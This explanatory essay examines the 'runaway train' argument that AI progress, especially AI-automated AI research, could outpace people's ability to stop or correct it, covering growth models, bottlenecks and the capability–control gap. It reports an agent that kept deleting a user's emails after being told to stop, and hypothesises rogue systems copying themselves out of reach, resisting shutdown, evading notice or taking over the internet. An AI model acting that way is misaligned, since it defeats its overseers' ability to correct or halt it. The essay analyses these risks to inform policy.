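# The "runaway train" argument about AI: whether progress could become too fast to stop or correct

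## What the argument says and where it comes from

People who make the "runaway train" argument hold that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may advance faster than anyone's ability to halt or correct them, and that past some point an attempt to stop would fail or require too great a sacrifice. If so, governments and companies have to act before that point. The ideas behind the argument go back to mathematicians who wrote about thinking machines in the 1950s and 1960s. In the 2020s, campaigners and policy researchers have used it to argue for licences, treaties and an outright halt.

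The machine-learning researcher David Krueger gives the fullest version of the image, in which a train is heading for a cliff and nobody knows where the cliff is. He borrows a second image from his former supervisor Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who describes the field as racing into a bank of fog. There may be no cliff in the fog, but if there is one, it could be anywhere, and a driver who sees only a short way ahead can stop in time only by going very slowly. The brakes also take time to work. For Krueger, braking means that the United States government decides to stop, that it reaches an agreement with China and perhaps a few other powers, and that the rest of the world then joins. Meanwhile, the brakes are wearing out, because every day AI companies get richer, manufacturers make more AI chips, and AI becomes more embedded in society and infrastructure. Krueger concludes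 that braking should start now.

Krueger is a campaigner as well as a researcher. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he helped set up one of the first government institutes for studying the risks of advanced AI, in the United Kingdom, and has since founded Evitable, an organisation that seeks enforceable international limits on AI capabilities. He has suggested that the most robust way to end the race would be to stop producing advanced AI chips. One can accept much of the runaway train argument without going that far. The train comparison also leaves out that AI has many developers, rather than one driver with one set of brakes, and that what counts as a brake depends on what one is trying to stop.

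### How AI systems are built

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. As the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), engineers train a model by setting up a computation that repeatedly adjusts billions or trillions of weights to improve the model's score on some task. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as a list of instructions, and Aguirre likens reading it off the weights to discerning thoughts by peering inside a brain. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training and inference both need compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and only a few companies build them.

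Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model, so ending the training of new models would not take existing ones out of use. Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and the developers cannot recall them.

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, as distinct from what it tends to do or what its operators allow. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its developers and users intend. Corrigibility is a narrower concept, meaning a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. People can repair a badly aligned system as long as it remains corrigible. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

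### The premises

Without the train, the argument looks like this:

1. AI capabilities are growing, and the growth may itself speed up.
2. The means of stopping or correcting AI improve more slowly than capabilities do, or get weaker.
3. If this goes on, there comes a point past which those means fail, or cost more than anyone will pay.
4. People may be unable to see that point before they pass it.
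5. Stopping takes time.
6. Therefore anyone who wants to be able to stop has to act early, before the danger is plain.

There is strong evidence that AI capabilities are growing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI firms. Some of this growth comes from more compute, and some comes from better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Whether growth will speed up is a separate question. The main reason to expect that it will is the automation of AI research, in which AI systems design, test and build better AI systems. If the better systems then help more, the result is a loop called recursive self-improvement. Aguirre expects a runaway in capability once AI systems are as good at AI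 research as human researchers. The argument does not require growth to speed up, though that would leave less time to act. Steady growth is enough if the means of stopping or correcting AI improve more slowly.

The premise about the means of stopping is also empirical, but it groups together off switches, company policies, laws and treaties, and each has its own trend. The signs of weakening that Krueger cites are mostly political and economic. Richer companies and deeper dependence on AI make a halt harder to agree on and more expensive to carry out, but they have little effect on whether an engineer can shut down a particular server.

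The step from a lag to a point of no return, after which stopping or correcting AI is no longer feasible, is partly conceptual. Stopping fails when it becomes too difficult for the means people have available. If cutting the power works equally well on more capable systems, capabilities can grow tenfold without making stopping any harder, and the means of stopping can lag behind them forever and still suffice. The argument therefore needs a link between capability and the difficulty of stopping. Krueger supplies one in reply to people who say that an AI is stuck in a computer and that someone can always unplug it. In his view, they assume that the system cannot use its influence over the outside world to gain abilities it lacks, but a capable enough system might pay people to help it, or trick them. Whether real systems could do this, and how well, is again an empirical question. The link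 is plausible for systems that can plan and act in the world but, as Krueger himself allows, weak for a program that only plays chess.

Krueger gives two reasons to doubt that people could see the point coming. The steady trends that forecasters rely on track particular measures, which may not be the ones that matter, and a new method could break the trends. Companies and governments have tried to get around this problem with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability written into a policy that are meant to trigger safeguards or a halt. A threshold helps if whoever set it guessed correctly where the point lies, or set it too early.

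Stopping anything takes some time, so the empirical question is how much. Stopping time is the time between the first reason to stop and the moment development, or a system, has actually stopped. If the point of no return comes at time T and stopping takes a time s, the effort has to begin no later than T − s. If clear warning signs appear a time w before T, waiting for them is safe only when w is longer than s. For example, if a treaty takes three years and the signs appear six months before T, the decision has to come two and a half years before the signs appear. If a switch takes ten seconds and an alarm sounds an hour before T, it is safe to wait for the alarm. The case for early action depends much more on how s compares with w than on the speed of progress itself.

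The conclusion also contains a "has to", which facts alone cannot establish. The first five premises establish at most a deadline. Whether to meet it depends on how bad the disaster would be and how much people would lose by slowing or stopping AI progress to avoid a danger that does not exist. Someone could accept every factual premise and still choose to continue for the sake of the benefits.

People can also accept only part of the argument and draw a smaller conclusion. If capabilities are growing and the brakes are lagging, that is already a reason to spend more on the brakes. If there is also a point of no return and stopping takes a long time, that is a reason to prepare laws, inspectors and draft agreements, even if no one ever uses them. Krueger's conclusion, which is to stop now, requires the further claims that the point may be close, that nobody will see it, and that overshooting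 is far worse than stopping needlessly.

### Three meanings of "stopping"

In discussions of the argument, "stopping AI" can mean switching off or correcting one system, one company halting its development, or governments halting development in general. Different people have the power to stop AI in each case, and stopping can take anywhere from seconds to years.

Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, recounts how an AI safety director at Meta watched her own AI agent delete her emails in bulk while she repeatedly told it to stop. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps on its own.) Her instructions to the program failed, but the incident is no evidence that control over the machine running it had failed as well. A working off switch on one computer is of little use, however, once a system has spread. Krueger has pointed out in an online comment that people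 cannot stop a rogue AI that is already on the loose unless they track down or contain all the copies.

A company halts by ending its training runs, withdrawing its models from use, or both. Its managers can order this without asking a foreign government, but they cannot order competitors to follow or recall open weights, so the train, in Krueger's sense, keeps moving if only one company halts. In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow its work, as Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. His plan was for both governments and companies like his own.

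Governments can bind every company in their territory and, through international agreements, companies elsewhere, but they are slow. Their great advantage is their leverage over the supply of chips. Aguirre notes that only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware, and proposes that governments use this bottleneck to enforce hard caps on the compute used for training and inference.

Aguirre's position shows how the argument can hold in one sense and fail in another. He thinks people would have no meaningful way to control a superhuman AI that can improve itself, once it exists. Yet he also thinks governments can prevent anyone from building one, but lack the political and social will. The reverse is also possible. Every AI system in the world might shut down promptly on command while rival states fail for decades to agree on a halt. Evidence for one kind of failure is therefore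 poor evidence for another, so an agent that carries on deleting emails is little reason to think treaties are impossible.

The three affect one another. A system that has copied itself out of its developer's reach could keep running despite a government's halt, and could even do AI research of its own. If a halt comes early enough, the next model won't be built, so nobody will have to rely on being able to switch it off.

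### What the argument does not assume

Many people first meet the argument alongside a stronger one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, sets out the stronger version in *The Problem* (2024). *The Problem* argues that AI has no ceiling at human level. It cites the board game Go as a precedent, where in about a year programs went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. It adds that digital systems can redesign themselves and so enter a feedback loop. It then claims that superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building it with present methods is human extinction.

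The runaway train argument can hold even if AI is not hostile. A system's wrong goals may be innocent, or it may have no goals to speak of. A system that nobody can stop in time is dangerous even if it is only carrying out a badly worded instruction, and a whole industry can become unstoppable even if all its products do what their users ask. Hostility would make D larger, since a hostile system would resist being stopped, but it is only one of several causes of difficulty.

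The argument also doesn't require superintelligence to be near. In *Radical Optionality*, a paper on how to regulate AI that could transform society, Winter and Bullock argue that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern such systems and so cannot wait until the systems exist. They address anyone who believes transformative AI is possible, and don't try to predict when it will arrive. They can leave the date open because institutions take a long time to build and do some good whenever the technology comes. The date matters much more to the case for a halt today, because the further off the danger is, the more years of benefit a halt gives up and the more likely people are to learn something useful in the meantime.

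### Where the ideas come from

The idea that machines would eventually escape human control was already around in the early days of computing. Alan Turing raised it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. He suggested that intelligent machines, once they existed, would soon outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, in which a country has destroyed its machinery for fear of what it might become. Turing predicted the outcome but did not explain how control would be lost or what anyone might do about it.

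The argument's concern with speed comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a December 1959 lecture published in *Science*, disputes the belief that people can interfere at any time with a machine they have made. People might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but they may do so long after it has finished its task, just as a car may already have hit the wall by the time its driver reacts.

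Wiener saw that controlling a machine requires knowing when to stop it as well as being able to. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. When a machine works through its data faster than people can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". This is the premise about visibility, applied to a single machine. Neither of his two examples involves malice. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and might drown before he finds the spell that stops it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

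Wiener thought a machine could escape human control without being cleverer than people. The learning programs of his day could beat their own programmers at draughts after ten to twenty hours of play, and he concluded that they had escaped their makers' "completely effective control". That overstates it, since a programmer who loses at draughts can still switch off the computer. His remark about pace has held up better. He wrote that people and machines work on two time scales that do not fit together well. Amodei makes a similar point about institutions when he compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Wiener wanted human understanding to keep up with the performance of the machines, and he called it naive to assume that going faster is always better, but he did not ask for a halt.

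The idea of acceleration comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good also thought that if engineers could build a machine with the intellect of an ordinary person, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

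People often quote Good's remark that the first such machine is the last invention mankind need ever make, but the sentence goes on to add a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good conceded that humanity might become redundant, but his advice was the opposite of Krueger's. He opens the paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine *early*, because he thought it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. People who share the belief in runaway growth can therefore disagree about whether to speed up AI development or hold it back, depending on how likely they think the machine is to be docile and how dangerous they think the world would be without it.

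*The Danger of Runaway AI* (Davidson, 2023) turns the argument into a proposal for legislation. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described how developers could lose control of AI by building systems that surpass people at things like strategy, hacking and research, designing them to pursue goals autonomously, and accidentally giving them unintended goals. He put the danger five to twenty years away and argued that it could emerge very suddenly, especially if AI had by then sped up AI research. Because rules written only after governments see the problem might come into force too late, he proposed that governments require frontier developers to be licensed in advance. His version contains all of the argument's premises, but the one who may be too slow to stop is a regulator rather than Wiener's driver, and the remedy falls well short of a halt.

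Davidson has since become more worried about timing. In a later interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at around 50 per cent. He added that an explosion driven by better software alone could go largely unnoticed outside the company where it happened, because it would need no new data centres. He did not think it was time to pause yet, but he thought that time might be approaching. Because international coordination takes so long, he thought governments should have an agreement ready before they need it.

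## How AI research done by AI could speed itself up

Recursive self-improvement would take place in an AI company's own research department. AI models do some of the research, and the company uses the resulting methods to build new models that can do more of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this loop could compress years of progress into months. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software, meaning training methods, data and code, because a company can use an improved model in its research almost at once. Better chips come more slowly because people have to build the factories and data centres.

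AI could supply much of the labour that AI research needs. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. If models were as good as expert researchers and needed no more compute to run than today's, the same compute could therefore do the work of about 20 million people, give or take a factor of ten.

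Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Researchers need ideas worth testing too, and they tend to use up the easy ones first. Once they find a better method, the company still has to train a model with it, which requires data and, for the largest runs, takes three months or more.

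AI already does much of the routine part of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, making a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But Anthropic's staff choose the test's goal and the measure of success.

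### A simple growth model

Let A stand for the quality of a company's software, so that when A doubles, the company gets the same results from half the compute. Let E stand for research effort. Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is how fast software improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β, which rises with effort and falls as past progress accumulates.

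Every time A doubles, the next doubling requires 2^β times as much research output as the last one did. When people do all the research, a company can meet that demand only by hiring, which is why fields from farming to chip-making have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. If AI does all the research, effort grows with the software itself, because a model that needs half the compute can run in twice as many copies. Each doubling of A then doubles E and multiplies research output by 2^λ. So:

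time for the next doubling = 2^(β−λ) × time for the last doubling

Progress speeds itself up if λ is greater than β, meaning that each doubling of software raises research output by more than the next doubling requires. Economists often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

A modest difference in these exponents has large effects. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

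| | Each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last | Each takes the same time | Each takes 1.2 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third doubling | 2.9 months | 6 months | 8.6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.4 months | 6 months | 12.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1 week | 6 months | 31 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 19 months | 5 years | 13 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. In the fast case, an endless series of doublings would be over within 20 months, since 6 / (1 − 0.7) = 20. In the slow case, AI still does all the research and the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

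If β is 1, the fast case corresponds to an r of about 1.5 and the slow case to about 0.74. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, and Chan and colleagues build on their results. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast as today within about 17 months. But the 90 per cent ranges around the estimates are wide, and for two of the three subfields they include both the fast case and the slow one.

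The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people named on published papers, which is a rough guide to how much research people did. Most estimates of r also leave out improvements developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, and including them would raise the estimates. But compute grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Economists have also tested such equations mainly on industries that grow by a few per cent a year.

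The 20-month total assumes that each doubling can happen as quickly as the calculation requires. In the fast case, the third doubling already has to fit into less than three months, the length of a large training run today. Companies can shorten the wait by improving the same model repeatedly instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how far that can go. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) proves that capabilities cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time, the time it takes to go round the loop once, falls rapidly towards zero. He also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. Growth like that would be enough for the runaway train argument. If ten years of progress happened in two, it would be over before a treaty that takes three years to negotiate was finished.

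Any acceleration would eventually end, because r has to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, so its duration also matters. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), expect it to last for several tenfold gains. In the fast case above, an acceleration that ended after one tenfold gain would take about 14 months and leave progress a little over three times as fast as at the start. That would be disruptive, but an institution that could double or triple its own pace might keep up.

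### Compute and judgement as bottlenecks

So far, labour has been the model's only input. If research also needs something that AI labour cannot replace, speeding up the labour helps less. If a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, and only the coding becomes eight times faster, the day's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of a day, so the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would get only twice as much done. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

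That calculation assumes that code and other work always go together in fixed proportions. Often one can partly make up for the other: a researcher with plenty of code can try ten variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Economists commonly describe this kind of give and take with a Cobb–Douglas function, which here would be

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

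Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa applied this reasoning to real figures in a note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding, Kwa estimated a 2.8-fold gain in a researcher's total output. The estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily code can substitute for other work.

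One of his results bears on the bottleneck objection. If code and other work were needed in fixed proportions, Anthropic's researchers would have had no use for eight times as much code. They would have put the time they saved into their other work, and their code output could at most have doubled. The eightfold rise is therefore evidence against a strict bottleneck at that point in the process, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

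Writing more code with AI may not mean getting proportionally more done. In an early 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they were allowed to use AI. Kwa calculated that correcting for these extra lines could reduce the estimated gain to a factor of about 2. People also use AI to write things they would not have bothered with before, such as a web page for viewing one experiment, and some may write more code because it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5. He did not count help outside coding, which would raise the figure, and he noted that some colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

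Research still speeds up less than researchers do, because their experiments need compute. Kwa borrowed a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. By this rule, research goes 1.8 times as fast when researchers work 2.8 times as fast, and they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double its pace.

The same weights could turn the growth model's fast case into its slow one. If AI labour doubles while compute for experiments stays fixed, research effort rises by a factor of only 2^0.55. This lowers the effective λ from 1.40 to 0.77, which is below β, so each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last. The correction is unnecessary if the historical estimate of λ = 1.40 already isolates the effect of labour. But Chan and colleagues consider it possible that the estimate also includes the effect of compute,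 which was growing at the same time. In that case, a software explosion could fail even after AI has taken over every researcher's job.

There is little evidence on how far AI companies can replace compute with labour. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this and got inconclusive results. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Some methods help mainly at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A stands for research discoveries and T for training compute. Under this formula, once A exceeds T, further discoveries don't help until the company gets more chips.

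Those who expect an explosion reply that researchers can already use small experiments to predict how some methods will behave in large ones, and that AI could get better at this. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found methods that suit ever larger computers because those were the computers they had. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for and found other methods. Kwa notes that compute actually triples every year, which by his weights multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if labour doesn't grow.

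The other possible bottleneck is judgement about which experiments to run and which results to believe. To test this, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the human or the AI had chosen better. The best model won 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher's own choice had been strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The 20 per cent figure is more relevant to whether AI could direct research by itself, because a research leader has to match people at their best.

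Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the whole field come years apart. Even if AI never acquires good judgement, each person could direct far more work than before. Good judgement may also be a skill that models lack for a while and then pick up, as they did with explaining jokes. However, the company has already run into Amdahl's law, because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

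### Working back from a doubled pace

Kwa reasoned from the amount of code to the pace of research. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's November 2026 finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. She asks how much faster the company's researchers must be working if AI is the cause.

AI capabilities depend on better methods and on training compute. If only the methods improve faster, they have to speed up by more than overall progress does. For example, if methods and compute each used to contribute one unit of progress, and the total doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, methods must now contribute three. Cotra estimates the required speed-up in methods at 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size and cause of the measured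 acceleration are uncertain.

Better methods in turn come from labour and from compute for experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight in a Cobb–Douglas function, so a given speed-up in methods requires the square of that speed-up in labour. Making methods improve 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each discovery takes more work several months into the acceleration than it did at the beginning. To account for this, she raises her estimate of the required labour speed-up to about 10 times.

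To say that AI speeds up labour tenfold is a stronger claim than to say that it makes the staff ten times larger, because people on a larger staff get in each other's way and have to wait for each other's results. Cotra compares the speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day that passes outside.

Each step rests on an assumption, and some of them matter more than others:

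| Assumption | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|
| AI caused the acceleration | If faster growth in compute or staff caused part of it, the speed-up of labour is smaller. If AI made methods improve only 1.5 times as fast, the square is about 2.3. |
| Labour and experiments carry equal weight | If labour carries two-thirds of the weight, the range is 3 to 5. If it carries one-third, the range is 8 to 27. |
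| Labour can partly replace experiments | If compute is a strict bottleneck, no speed-up of labour is enough, and the acceleration must have another cause. |
| Ideas get harder to find | If they do not, the range stays at 4 to 9. If they get harder faster than Cotra supposes, the figure is above 10. |

Cotra calls the result very uncertain but says it fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Those reports are weak support, because experienced programmers tested by METR in early 2025 thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Kwa's much lower figure does not contradict Cotra's, since it covers only coding and describes the company several months earlier.

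In Cotra's account, the acceleration compounds if better models speed up the researchers, who then build still better models. What she calls the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her own arithmetic also gives a reason for caution. Suppose, as in the example above, that methods and compute contributed equally at the start. For overall progress to become four times as fast as it used to be, methods would have to improve seven times as fast, and labour would have to speed up 49-fold, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Further acceleration therefore depends on whether each new generation of models adds enough labour to meet these steeply rising requirements.

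### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and METR researchers, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster even with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which is how much faster methods improve when research effort grows faster. They set it at about 1. The second is how strongly better methods raise capabilities, which they estimate at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much research effort increases when models gain one point on the index. With the other two at these values, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

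Nobody has measured that increase directly. As a rough check, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the start of that period found no clear benefit from AI for programmers, and in early 2026 Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Even with that estimate, which the economists think is too high, the loop was too weak to sustain itself.

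Progress can therefore speed up a great deal without being self-sustaining. To meet the condition, research effort would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points. Cotra's tenfold figure is for labour alone, and with her equal weights it amounts to about a threefold rise in total effort. AI could have doubled Anthropic's pace while the company still needed a growing supply of chips to keep accelerating. The difference matters to anyone who wants to stop AI progress, because an acceleration that depends on new chips would ease off if deliveries stopped, while a self-sustaining one would continue in existing data centres.

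The 9 per cent is also an average, and the economists believe the latest models add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. In comments on the paper for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the effect of better models on the pace of discovery the most uncertain part of the loop. They list several ways an acceleration could fade, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

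One of those ways is a growth spurt, in which AI speeds up only part of the work. If training a model consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by about half, then hardly falls further until somebody improves the other process. The acceleration could also be limited to certain skills. AI may become very good at tasks with quick and certain feedback, such as coding and mathematics, while skills that are hard to test lag behind. It could still improve its own training methods rapidly, because that requires only the narrow skills.

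Cunningham and Manish Shetty's "apple-picking" model, published in spring 2026, describes a similar pattern. Each generation of AI agents quickly picks the apples within its reach, meaning improvements that take patience more than insight, and then gains little from further effort. One agent may do as much as one person, but a second agent adds much less than a second person would, because it picks from the same apples. In one of their examples, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together brought a gain of 11 per cent. Muon, a training method invented by people working on a similar model, had by itself cut training time by 21 per cent. If research by AI generally works this way, each new model brings a one-time jump, and the company then goes back to investing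 in people. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, notes that gains over a few generations do not show that improvement will keep accelerating.

One reply is that new AI models come out every few months, so a series of jumps can look like steady growth, and each jump helps to build the model that makes the next one. Another is that people's inventions put new improvements within the agents' reach. The apple-picking model is a good reason to expect diminishing returns while AI does only part of the research, but it doesn't apply once AI can do everything that human researchers do, including inventing the next Muon.

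### Why researchers disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would magnify other dangers or outpace people's ability to adapt. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, yet 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven researchers named compute as a possible limit, and 15 distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, which many of them expected to be harder for AI.

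People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Some academics said that companies have investors to impress, and others admitted that colleagues who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies.

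The numbers are weak evidence of views across the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and recruited others because they had written about the subject. One co-author, David Krueger, campaigns for a halt. The interviews are more useful as a record of the participants' reasons.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined this disagreement at a workshop in July 2025, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often talked past each other because they pictured research differently. Some imagined AI taking over more and more tasks until progress exploded. Others imagined the same takeover but with returns too small to sustain the explosion,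 which corresponds to an r below 1. A third picture was Amdahl's law, in which the tasks AI cannot do limit the speed of progress. The fourth, which the report calls the expanding pie, was that people keep discovering that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people remain central to progress even though it may be very fast.

New evidence does not easily settle the matter, because each side can explain it. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as evidence of limited intelligence, while an optimist about AI progress could blame poor software tools and expect a sudden improvement once someone fixed them. When AI takes over another task, one side sees more labour for automating the rest, while the other concludes that the task was unusually easy to define and check, and expects the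 next ones to be harder. It is difficult to tell whether a bottleneck exists until it starts to limit progress. Even so, Toner and colleagues found broad agreement that an explosion was possible and that governments should start preparing for one.

Both groups of experts gave their views before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies. Those companies hold most of the data that could now narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see which made more difference. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The economists also looked for the share of research spending that goes on running AI models as researchers, but found no public figure for any company.

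## Whether safety work keeps pace with capabilities

Fast AI research threatens people's ability to stop AI only if the means of control fall behind. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put this comparison into symbols. They write C_AI(t) for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t. C_control(t) stands for how well people can find out what AI systems are doing, limit it and stop it, counting the efforts of companies and governments as well as technical safeguards. The capability–control gap is the difference between them:

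G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

G rises when capabilities grow faster than control (dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt). C_control excludes recovery after a disaster, which the two authors treat separately.

They also warn that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because the existing safeguards may have plenty of margin. Nor is a steady gap reassuring if the situation was unsafe to begin with. Some invented numbers, with both quantities on the same scale, illustrate this:

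| | Capabilities | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide margin, gap rising | 10 → 20 | 50 → 55 | −40 → −35 |
| No margin, gap steady | 60 → 65 | 50 → 55 | 10 → 10 |
| Capabilities double, control grows by half | 10 → 20 | 50 → 75 | −40 → −55 |

In the last row, capabilities grow by a larger percentage than control, but the gap still shrinks. METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are improving twice as fast as before is therefore not enough to determine whether G is rising or falling, even combined with the percentage by which control has improved.

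Putting real numbers into the formula would require measuring both quantities in the same unit, and Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure. Time is one possible unit. A company that runs AI agents could estimate how long an agent would need to do irreversible damage, and how long staff would need to notice and cut off its access. If the first figure is two hours and the second is thirty minutes, the margin is ninety minutes. The company could repeat the exercise with every new model. The test would have to include agents that try to avoid notice, since control that works only on cooperative systems is of little use. Even then, the result would hold only for one company and one kind of damage. Most of the available evidence is much narrower and shows only how often particular models misbehave in particular tests.

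### Learning from failures that have already appeared

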